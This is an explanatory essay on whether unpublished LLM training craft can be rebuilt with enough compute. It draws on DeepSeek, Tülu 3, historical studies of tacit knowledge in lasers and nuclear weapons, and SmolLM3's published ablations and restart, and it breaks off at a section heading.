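# Can unpublished AI training know-how be rebuilt by anyone with enough compute?

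## What the dispute is about and how it can be tested

Large language models are computer programs that learn to continue text by processing enormous amounts of it. The companies that build the strongest ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish only part of their methods. They withhold training craft, which consists of settings, data choices, the order of steps, ways of finding faults, and judgement about what to try next. One example is an unpublished figure for how much computer code to include in the training data. Some craft is also tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer may look at the error curve of a running job and feel sure that the job will fail, but be unable to explain why.

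People in the field disagree about how hard unpublished training know-how is to rebuild. Some think it comes from running a great many experiments, so a newcomer with enough computing power can reproduce it. Others think the newcomer would also need skilled people and a well-run organisation, which chips cannot replace. Governments that restrict chip exports are in effect acting on the first view, and companies that guard their methods are acting on the second.

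### How developers build a model

Developers first gather books, code and web pages, filter out the worst material, and split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. They also choose an architecture, the layout of the network's calculations. Nearly every current model uses some version of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token, and a procedure adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the average error, or loss. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so in post-training developers train it further on example answers, human ratings, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

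All of this uses compute, which people measure in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), GPU-hours (one graphics chip working for one hour) or money. Pre-training takes six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The final training run, which produces the released model, comes late in development. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described a typical lead-up when the Chinese company Tencent released its model Hunyuan-Large (Clark (2024), in *Import AI 391*). Tencent's researchers first trained a scaling ladder, a series of small models with 10 million to 1 billion active parameters. They fitted a curve to the results and used it to choose the large model's size and amount of training data. Hunyuan-Large has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for any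 one token, and Clark estimated that its final run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. By the rule of thumb, that is more than a thousand times the compute used for the largest model in the ladder.

The ladder counts as experiment compute, which is all research and development compute not spent on final training runs. Ablations count too. In an ablation, a team changes one element of the recipe and compares the result with an unchanged baseline. For example, it might train the same small model twice, once with duplicate web pages in the data and once without.

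Together, these tests use a lot of compute. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* gives an insider's figures for Tülu 3, a mid-sized post-training project at the research institute Ai2 that started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The team evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), hundreds of them from its own experimental runs. About 80% of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and finished within a day on 8 or 32 chips, while only a handful used the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. The project kept between 100 and 600 GPUs running for four to five months, or roughly 0.3 to 2.2 million GPU-hours.

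The experimenters hope to find an efficiency gain, which is how many times more compute the old recipe would need to match the new one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* measures it by loss, so a gain of 2 means reaching the same loss with half the compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that frontier companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and every once in a while 10.

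Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that their gains grow with the amount of compute. The Transformer is the standard example. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, illustrates this with made-up numbers, suggesting that the factor by which the Transformer beat its predecessor might be ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A developer who can afford only small training runs will underrate or discard a change like that.

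### Four kinds of craft

Numerical settings are the part of craft that money buys most directly. They include the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the balance between model size and data. For about two years the field followed a mistaken rule that put too much compute into size and too little into data. DeepMind's Chinchilla work corrected the rule in 2022, which took a large budget more than a flash of insight. Byrnes suggests the correction was delayed because the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and because exposing it took a whole set of massive runs.

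Another kind of know-how is yes-or-no findings about what works, such as whether a network that activates only part of itself for each token holds up at full scale, or whether a model can learn long chains of reasoning by trial and error on checkable problems. Such answers can be expensive to find but very easy to pass on, because they fit in a sentence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners knew they could run once one had done it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months. The newsletter also repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

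Fault-finding is harder to learn in advance. Byrnes imagines a company that gets 60% of the theoretical speed out of its chips, buys more of them, and drops to 40% because the connections between them now cause trouble. Its engineers then have to get it back to 60%. A fault that comes from the size of the cluster will not turn up in a one-day test on eight chips. A newcomer can rent the large cluster, but some of its runs will stall or be ruined while it learns to fix such faults.

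That leaves judgement about what to test, since no company can test everything. In a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said one of its best-known inventions began as a young researcher's idea. The researcher thought of an alternative to the usual attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that relates tokens to each other, and a team then spent months getting it to work. It cut memory use to between 5 and 13% of the common design's. More compute would have allowed more attempts, but it is less clear that it would have supplied the idea. Interconnects likewise lists managing "yolo runs", big bets made without experimental backing, as a coveted skill.

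### The premises of the reduction claim

The reduction claim is that training craft is mainly the output of experiment compute, so that enough compute can regenerate it. It needs three premises:

1. Craft consists of experimental results.
2. Compute buys experiments.
3. The staff needed to run the experiments are easy to obtain.

Few people would dispute premise 2 as a general statement. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that researchers "must run experiments to develop and validate algorithmic innovations", and by Epoch AI's account most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. But there are exceptions, some of which Liang described to investors in May 2026, according to a transcript that leaked in July. Neither he nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript at that point, though *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution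 that invested in DeepSeek vouched for it. In the version published by The Low Down, *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says that exploratory research needs ideas and very few chips. He adds that the labelling of high-quality data can expand only at a certain pace, which neither money nor chips determine. He expects Chinese firms to have the labelling problem largely under control within a year, so the delay is temporary, though more compute would not shorten it.

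Premise 1 fits numerical settings and yes-or-no findings well, but it fits less well when results depend on one another. Byrnes cites experiments in which researchers reversed modern changes to the Transformer. Reversing the changes one at a time did more damage than reversing all of them together, so a list of separate findings would have misstated how much each change helped.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models matched the score of two openly documented 2023 model families on one language test, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter found no obvious explanation in the Gopher paper. Byrnes replied that the training data might explain the result, since Gopher's contained about 20 times more text from books. Even with the paper available, neither of them could tell which experiment a rival should repeat.

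Liang makes the boldest defence of premise 3. He told the investors that the shortage of AI talent "is only a phase", of the kind that ends in two or three years as large numbers of people learn the trade. The Tülu 3 account suggests that he overlooks the difference between applying published methods and working out unpublished ones. More than 20 authors worked on the project, but Interconnects estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply its methods now that they are public, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. Staff who can apply published methods may well be easy to find, but the reduction claim depends on finding staff who can work out the methods themselves.

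Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, and firms respond by using 5% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 0.5. In the standard model, any value below 1 means that a fixed staff caps what a firm can achieve, however many chips it adds.

### Who holds which view

The strong form of the reduction claim is that compute is enough. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano came close to this in 2018, in a passage that Byrnes quotes. He wrote that if smart graduate students from 1990 had the hardware, software and data of 2017 and a big budget, "it would not take them long" to get near the state of the art. He thought 20 of them might manage it in three years. But he assumed they would be "reasonably well managed", and people who doubt the claim would want him to explain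 what that involves. Clark reached a similar conclusion from Hunyuan-Large, writing that "competency is everywhere, it's just compute that matters". One paper by a team at one of China's richest technology companies is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

Liang takes this view too, according to the 2026 minutes. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, quotes him as attributing all the visible differences in talent, model capabilities and applications to computing power. A summary in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), attributes the difference in talent to researchers having fewer chances to experiment when they have too little compute, so on this account compute produces skill as well.

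The weak form of the claim is that compute is the main cost, which leaves room for other things to matter. Epoch AI's newsletter concludes that compute is "the biggest factor" in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that greater efficiency probably can't make up for having a tenth as much of it. Interconnects calls compute "still the largest determining factor of success" and says a company with fewer than 500 H100 chips should probably not try to build state-of-the-art models above 7 billion parameters. In a statistical analysis, *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute.

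According to the skill-barrier view, talent and organisation limit a developer independently of its compute. Liang is also the best spokesman for this view. In the 2024 interview, he said that innovation in China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, not capital. He said that his staff "accumulate know-how" and form a culture capable of innovation: "That's our moat." He conceded that technology has no secrets, but said that replication takes time and money. Interconnects belongs in this camp as well as the weak one. It describes organisations that do plenty of good small-scale research and then fail by "not being able to put it together", because of internal politics or because managers impose decisions that no experiment supports.

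One person can hold both the weak form and the skill-barrier view, since only the strong form contradicts that view. In 2024 Liang was explaining why he gave his inventions away, and in 2026 he was talking to investors about a gap that money might help to close. According to Huxiu's summary of the later talk, the one interest he would not compromise on was keeping his team together. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* likewise reports from the minutes that he credits DeepSeek's success to the teamwork of "regular people". This emphasis on the team fits badly with the strong form, because a founder who believed that compute could replace his team would have less reason to keep it together.

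### Three ways to obtain craft

A firm without the know-how can repeat the experiments, hire people who already know the results, or copy the results from papers, leaks or the outputs of other companies' models. Only repeating the experiments tests the claim that know-how reduces to compute, because the other routes depend on somebody else having run the experiments first.

Hiring a few people from another company transfers only as much of its tacit know-how as they carry. Epoch AI points out that this happens in both directions, since researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral and the richest companies poach from everyone.

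Copying from papers and leaks works best for findings that can be stated briefly. The podcaster Shawn Wang told ChinaTalk that outsiders had hints of GPT-4's design "just because people talk". A guest on his show had leaked that it used a mixture of experts, the partly active kind of network described above. Fuller reconstructions take longer. Epoch AI cites a small academic team that tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, from limited public information. Within seven months, the team had a model that scored about 80% on a measure where the original scored 90%. Copying has not replaced experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

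A rival can get a better model through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one, but learns little about how the stronger model was made. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition test, against R1's 79.8%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI expects a rival that distills R1 to still need its own systems for trial-and-error training.

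### What each view predicts

The views come apart most clearly over two sorts of firm.

| View | Much compute, little experience | Little compute, much experience |
|---|---|---|
| Strong form | Matches the leaders with ordinary staff, once its experiments and final run are complete | Falls behind as rivals scale up and rediscover its methods |
| Weak form | Comes close, but uses more compute than a practised firm would | Stretches its compute several-fold, yet cannot close a tenfold gap |
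| Skill-barrier view | Releases weak or late models until its people or organisation change | Stays near the frontier and makes discoveries that richer firms miss |

Real firms seldom fit neatly into one column. A rich newcomer usually hires veterans in its first months, so if it succeeds, both sides can cite it as evidence. The order of events is more informative, because improvement after chip deliveries favours the strong form, while improvement after new hires or a reorganisation favours the skill-barrier view. An experienced firm with few chips may owe its position partly to distillation, which Epoch AI guesses could make a tenfold compute gap several times smaller without closing it. A delay in matching a rival is weak evidence on its own, because even a firm that learned every method on the day of the rival's release would need perhaps three months for its own training run.

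Compute can also substitute for know-how without rebuilding it. In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice the compute of the best foreign ones because of weaker model structure and training methods, and twice again because of less efficient use of data, for a total of four times the compute for the same result. A company with four times the chips could have matched that result without learning the better methods. A high benchmark score from a rich newcomer is therefore poor evidence that it has rebuilt anyone's know-how, unless the compute behind the score is also known.

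## Lasers and nuclear weapons as earlier tests of tacit knowledge

Sociologists were studying how unwritten skill passes between laboratories decades before anyone trained a large language model. Much of the support for the skill-barrier view comes from two of their studies, one of a cheap laser and one of the atomic bomb. In both cases, people with good written accounts of a device struggled to build it. The reduction claim depends on whether they could have succeeded by experimenting, without help from anyone who already knew how.

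### Copying the TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got past about half an atmosphere. Its designers sent very short electrical pulses across the gas, too short for a spark to form. They called it the transversely excited atmospheric laser, or TEA laser. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

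Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, found seven British laboratories that, in the summer of 1971, had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even though several had tried and the sources included preprints and internal reports.

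The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins traced 12 main transfers of information, four of which involved someone moving between laboratories for a long period. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser, and both failed.

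Researchers deliberately left some details out of the articles. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article shows you have done the work, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". In other cases the builders did not know what mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance (an electrical property) of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. A Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience. Another laboratory handed over equations for the shape of its electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. One group of recipients found this impossible, but a second British group filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

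The banister rail supports the reduction claim at least as much as it supports the importance of tacit knowledge, which is what such details usually persuade people of. A laboratory that tried a few crude shapes would have learned that the precision was unnecessary. The Canadians had reached the laser by trial and error, despite assurances that it could not work, and one builder had four contradictory theories of the later version. In a footnote, Collins says that one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians on that version. He accepts that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. He therefore has strong evidence that reading is a poor substitute for personal contact, but much weaker evidence that experiments are.

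One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run or explain why, and gave up. Experimenting only helps people who have some idea of what to vary next. In a later case, Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away. They succeeded only in 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of that delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

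### Which kinds of tacit knowledge trials can recover

Collins later decided that the term "tacit knowledge" covered too much, and in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of his 2010 book on the subject, he divides it into relational, somatic and collective knowledge. According to the summary at Chicago Reference, relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but can't explain, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and includes the rules of language and the understanding a cyclist needs to ride in traffic.

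Repeated trials should recover relational knowledge, since an experiment can uncover a fact that someone could have stated. They also recover somatic knowledge, though each learner has to practice individually, and very little of AI training depends on physical skill. Collective knowledge is harder to recover because people acquire it by living and working among others who have it. An isolated team would have to develop its own culture, and more experiments would not guarantee a good one.

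It therefore matters which kind of tacit knowledge laboratory craft is. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, reads Collins as counting craft as collective when it cannot be passed on without an exchange of staff. On that reading, a good deal of craft could not be rebuilt through experiments. But knowledge about the transformer and the electrodes seems relational, because Collins explains each in a few sentences. Numerical settings and yes-or-no findings in AI training are relational in the same way, and so are most faults once somebody has traced them. Judgement about what to try next is the part of training craft that is most plausibly collective.

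### Rebuilding the atomic bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to nuclear weapons in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They asked whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if all design work stopped for, say, two generations. They concluded that documents would survive but much of the skill might not, so later designers would have to reinvent the weapons to a considerable extent.

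By 1943 physicists understood the principle of the nuclear bomb well enough that they expected building one to be easy. The first plan for Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory, provided for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a surprise in the physics of plutonium, which ruled out the simplest design. The laboratory had to use implosion instead, in which a shell of explosive squeezes the plutonium until a chain reaction can start. Much of the rest came from practical work such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles. Over 18 months the laboratory used more than 20,000 castings in test implosions.

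To study the modern period, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines, but said that these explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half, so they had to use judgement for the rest. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.

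That judgement came largely from test explosions. Designers predicted how much energy a device would release, exploded it, compared the result with their prediction and adjusted their program. They considered a prediction pretty good if the result came within 25% of it. During a voluntary three-year halt to testing that began in 1958, confidence in the programs grew, especially as senior people left. Then a test showed that the designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on their weapons. Skilled people working together in an established institution had gone wrong because they had no new test results to check their predictions against, which fits the reduction claim fairly well.

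When the United States stopped nuclear testing again in the 1990s, its laboratories turned to supercomputers and underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, these helped train a new generation of weapons scientists. Senior managers still say the weapons' reliability depends on expert judgement. Compute evidently helped train the experts, but without a full test it is hard to know how good their judgement is.

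Other countries' programmes come closer to the situation of a newcomer in AI. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for them:

| Country | Start of development | First test | Extensive contact with an earlier team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
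| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow, but still needed four years to build its own. The project's leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify asking for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid most of the original labour. Their bomb took five years, longer than the American original.

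These durations exaggerate the difficulty of design, because every country in the table also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium. The outcomes are better evidence. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without extensive contact with anyone who had built a bomb, and the first tests of all the overseas programmes appear to have worked. These countries recreated whatever tacit knowledge they lacked. However, they needed very large staffs to do it, and the reduction claim assumes that staff are easy to obtain.

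Iraq had no bomb by 1991, even though it had plenty of computing power and had been buying furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software since the mid-1970s. MacKenzie and Spinardi emphasize its shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed its probable source of plutonium. Pakistan apparently received a complete, tested design from China but still took several years to master implosion.

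### The Nth Country Experiment

At first sight, an American experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In May 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. A third joined in 1965. All three, David Dobson, David Pipkorn and Robert Selden, had received their doctorates in 1964 and had no background in weapons. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) puts their total effort at three person-years. They are probably the closest real counterpart to the graduate students Paul Christiano imagined, though they lacked the big budget.

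The three chose a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was a more interesting problem than the quicker uranium design. Late in 1965 they thought they were a month or two from finishing, but calculations they had expected to be routine led to what they called "a completely new level of understanding", and the final design took another year. They considered it credible without a test. The National Security Archive (2025) reports that James Frank, the Livermore physicist who coordinated the project, later told them a bomb built to their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

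But nobody built one. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the rules excluded engineering, fabrication and the production of nuclear material. The physicists never had to cast an explosive lens or machine plutonium, tasks that had taken up much of the work at Los Alamos and in the Soviet Union. Their test was also hypothetical. Livermore told them to assume it had taken place and gave them the results. The verdict that the bomb would work therefore came from experienced weapons designers, whose judgement the experiment was supposed to do without. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists among the requirements for a bomb a test site and institutions that can manage a large construction project, neither of which a paper design supplies.

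The three also had help that a small country might lack. Livermore staff ran calculations for them, although only with publicly known techniques. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done the job. But other rules held them back, because they could put technical questions to the staff only in writing and so never had to defend their ideas in front of other experts. They also got no feedback from building anything.

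The result is still hard to reconcile with a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument, which holds that a novice could not have produced a sound design at all. The most likely explanation is that early bombs could work despite small errors. Most of the designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had worked on compact modern warheads, where small errors can ruin the result. Dobson and his colleagues saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Similarly, if a newcomer to AI rebuilt a model from a few years ago, that would be weak evidence that the newcomer could match the best current models.

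### How far the comparison holds for AI training

The clearest difference between training models and designing nuclear weapons is the feedback. Developers can see the loss throughout a training run, and small experiments, like most of those for Tülu 3, finish within a day. A bomb designer got a few measurements from an explosion that destroyed the nearby instruments, and even the energy released was uncertain. If judgement comes from comparing predictions with results, people who can make hundreds of comparisons a year should develop it much faster than weapons designers did. This is an inference from how the work is done, since none of these studies looked at software teams learning to train models.

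Software also removes the problem that defeated the British group with the dead laser, who could not tell whether their copy really was a copy. Two runs with the same code, data and settings on the same machines should give nearly the same result, so a team that changes one setting can usually attribute the difference to it. A copied training script also includes the settings that nobody thought important enough to mention, the equivalents of the laser's transformer. A newcomer without the script still has to find those settings, but its experiments will be easier to interpret than a laser builder's were.

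Both advantages shrink at the largest scale. A team whose final run is far larger than the runs in its scaling ladder, as Tencent's was, relies on a prediction from small runs, much as weapons designers relied on their computer programs during the halt in testing. No treaty stops a rich newcomer from buying more full-size runs, but if each takes about three months and the newcomer wants to learn from one before starting the next, it can fit only four into a year. Running them at the same time would use up the compute sooner without giving the engineers time to apply what they had learned.

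## SmolLM3, a model whose experiments and mistakes were published

Few developers publish the experiments behind a language model, and fewer publish their mistakes. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets and also builds its own, published both for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on about 11 trillion tokens and released in July 2025. According to Hugging Face's release post, *SmolLM3* (2025), the model outperforms Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which are the same size, and is competitive with newer models a third larger. The company describes the experiments in a much longer document, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which it published that October and has since updated.

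Lewis Tunstall, who leads the company's post-training team, says that research papers leave out most of the choices that made a difference. Many of those choices are public for SmolLM3, so outsiders can see what the training know-how consisted of and what it cost. But the model is modest. Its final run used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, between 2% and 20% of Clark's estimate for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large.

### What the experiments cost

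Hugging Face lists all the compute it used for pre-training, in hours on Nvidia H100 chips. "Mid-training" here means the later stages, when the team changed the data mixture and trained the model to handle longer texts.

| Item | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 | 63.2% |
| Ablations for pre-training | 192 | 15 | 69,120 | 15.8% |
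| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Restart and debugging | 384 / 192 | 3 / 4 | 46,080 | 10.5% |
| Total | | | 437,760 | 100% |

Everything besides the final run used 161,280 GPU-hours, which is 58% of the run itself (161,280 / 276,480 = 0.583). This ratio is approximate. Elsewhere, the playbook gives 20 days of pre-training ablations instead of 15, which would raise the ratio to 67%. Hugging Face's release post gives the final run as 24 days, apparently without downtime, which would raise it to 73%. On any of these figures, the tests and repairs used less compute than the final run. The more than 100 ablations took 115,200 GPU-hours in total, so the average one used at most 0.4% of the final run's compute.

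Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, attribute 82.2% of the total compute for Ai2's Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to experiments, failed runs and ablations, compared with 37% for SmolLM3. Part of the difference is that they include post-training and the SmolLM3 table does not. They put the share at about 50% for earlier projects that concentrated on pre-training. SmolLM3 also started from the recipe of its predecessor, SmolLM2, and the table leaves out the compute Hugging Face used to develop that recipe.

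A few large experiments usually account for most of the money spent. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) covers an earlier series of Ai2 models with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters, and attributes about 70% of the environmental impact of their development to the 7- and 13-billion sizes. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) covers every run behind the speech model Moshi and finds that 13% of them used nearly 90% of the compute. Failed runs in that project were ten times as common as ablations, though each used less compute. A newcomer with a few dozen chips could therefore repeat most of a project's experiments but not afford the few that took most of the budget.

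### One ablation from start to finish

One of SmolLM3's ablations concerned attention, which a Transformer carries out through several heads working in parallel. Each head normally stores its own set of numbers for every earlier token. If every head did this in Llama 3 8B, a text of 8,192 tokens would need 4 GB of memory. Heads can share sets to save memory, but too much sharing makes the model worse, so the team tested how much sharing a small model could tolerate.

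The baseline for SmolLM3's experiments was a model with about 1 billion parameters, built to Meta's Llama 3.2 design, with 32 attention heads sharing 8 sets of keys and values. It was trained on 45 billion tokens of educational web pages, Python code and mathematics. Each training run takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, or 288 GPU-hours.

The team then trained variants with 1, 2, 4, 16 and 32 sets, keeping the data and other settings the same. More sets mean more parameters, and a larger model might perform better simply because it is larger, so the researchers removed one or two layers from the variants with 16 and 32 sets. All six models had between 1.20 and 1.24 billion parameters.

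The team then compared the loss curves and scored each model on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, using at most 1,000 questions from each test to save time. Models this early in training are bad at choosing between options marked A to D, so the researchers instead checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. A few tests gave noisy results, but the loss and the less noisy tests both showed that models with 1 or 2 sets did clearly worse than the one with 32, while those with 4, 8 or 16 roughly matched it.

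Sharing saves memory, so a tie was enough reason to choose it. The team repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, got the same result, and adopted sharing for SmolLM3. Sharing then became part of the baseline for the next ablation.

The six small runs used about 1,700 GPU-hours, or 0.6% of the final run. The reduction claim looks right for a question like this, since anyone with eight GPUs could have answered it in nine days. But somebody has to choose the question and write the code. The team never tested DeepSeek's memory-saving alternative to ordinary attention, because Hugging Face's training software did not support it at the time.

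Choosing which changes to test matters more when the changes affect one another. A team can test ten yes-or-no changes one at a time with ten runs and a baseline, but testing every combination would take 1,024 runs. Even at this small size, that would use about 295,000 GPU-hours, more than SmolLM3's final run. The SmolLM3 team instead added changes in sequence, starting with those that other developers had already used successfully.

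### Results that went against expectation

Adding scientific papers from arXiv, a large online archive, to the training data does not produce stronger models and can make small ones worse, even though such papers seem like ideal material. Hugging Face takes this finding from 2024 work by Shao and colleagues and suggests that the papers are too specialised and too narrow in style.

Aryabumi and colleagues had recommended that computer code make up a quarter of the training data, because it seemed to improve reasoning in ordinary language too. When the SmolLM3 team tried 25%, it was surprised to find that scores on English tests fell significantly. At 10% they were no better than with no code at all, and the team kept the 10% only because it wanted a model that could program. Companies tend to keep figures like this secret, but the team found a workable one with a few short runs.

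Adding books and long articles, which other developers use to help models with long texts, made no difference. In earlier projects, Hugging Face had also tried two published methods for choosing a data mixture by algorithm. Both tended to recommend more of whatever data was most plentiful, and neither worked better than picking candidate mixtures by hand and testing them. These are only two methods, but the results suggest that in 2025 compute was more useful for testing candidate mixtures than for proposing them.

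Some findings from small models did not hold in larger ones. The team compared optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters after each batch. In a model with 1 billion parameters, a newer optimizer called Muon reached a lower loss than the standard one, AdamW, once the team had tuned it. With 3 billion parameters, Muon diverged more often, meaning that the loss shot up and the run failed, so the team went back to AdamW. The team later suspected that a software bug was the cause but did not confirm this. Size alone can't explain the failures, because the Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, with a version of Muon. The SmolLM3 team may have rejected a good method because of a faulty experiment.

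MiniMax had a similar disappointment with a form of attention that uses less compute. It looked promising in small models on the usual tests, but the company's pre-training lead reported "clear deficits" in multi-step reasoning at larger scales, and MiniMax dropped it from its M2 model.

Hugging Face concludes that developers can confidently rule out a change that hurts a small model, but that they need to test a change that helps again at closer to full size. The first half of that rule is doubtful, because developers who followed it would reject any change that hurts small models but helps large ones. The team also made an exception to it for data. Very small models struggle with many languages that a larger one can learn, so the team ran its main tests of data mixtures on the full 3-billion-parameter model.

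### The restart after a trillion tokens

The engineers needed three attempts to get the final run going. Training speed collapsed within hours of the first launch, and monitoring showed that the worst drops coincided with slow disk reads. The 24 terabytes of training data were on the cluster's shared storage, which was so full that it kept removing parts of the data and fetching them back. The engineers copied all the data to drives inside each machine, which fixed the worst slowdowns.

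Sharp drops continued. The engineers could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out broken hardware. One remaining difference from the ablations was the planned number of training steps, about 3 million instead of 32,000, and the drops shrank when the engineers planned fewer steps. The cause was the dataloader, the program that feeds text to the chips, which built an index that grew with the number of steps. With the cluster already reserved, they switched to the dataloader from SmolLM2 instead of repairing the new one.

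Speed was now steady, but the loss curve looked noisier than before. The noise reminded the team of a shuffling bug it had found a few years earlier. The replacement dataloader was reading long documents from start to finish, so a single bad file could fill a whole batch. Reshuffling the data took about an hour.

The second launch went smoothly for two days. At around 1 trillion tokens, the loss was falling, the test scores were rising and the logs showed nothing wrong. But the team had kept checkpoints of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a similar recipe. SmolLM3 had nearly twice as many parameters and better data, yet its scores were lower than SmolLM2's had been at the same point.

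The team had already tested every change to the architecture and data, so the most obvious remaining difference from SmolLM2 was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer of a network across several chips. SmolLM3 needed two chips because it didn't fit on one, as SmolLM2 had. Nobody had thought to test the split separately, because the 3-billion-parameter ablations had used it too and their results had made sense.

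To check, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model twice with SmolLM3's data and settings, once split across two chips and once not. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores. They compared the weights of the two models and found the cause. Before training starts, a program fills the network with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Both chips were using the same seed, so the two parts of each layer began with correlated numbers instead of independent ones. The model still learned, but less efficiently. The engineers fixed this by adding each chip's position in the pair, 0 or 1, to its seed.

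After the fix, the split and unsplit models matched. To check for other faults, the team also trained one 3-billion-parameter model on SmolLM2's recipe and another on SmolLM3's. The results now came out in the expected order, with SmolLM3 first, SmolLM2's recipe at the larger size second, and the original SmolLM2 last. The team had found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap. It then discarded the trillion tokens of training and began again. If it had carried on with the original run, the team thinks it would probably have ended up with a model about as good as SmolLM2 that cost almost twice as much to train.

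### Which faults more compute would have found

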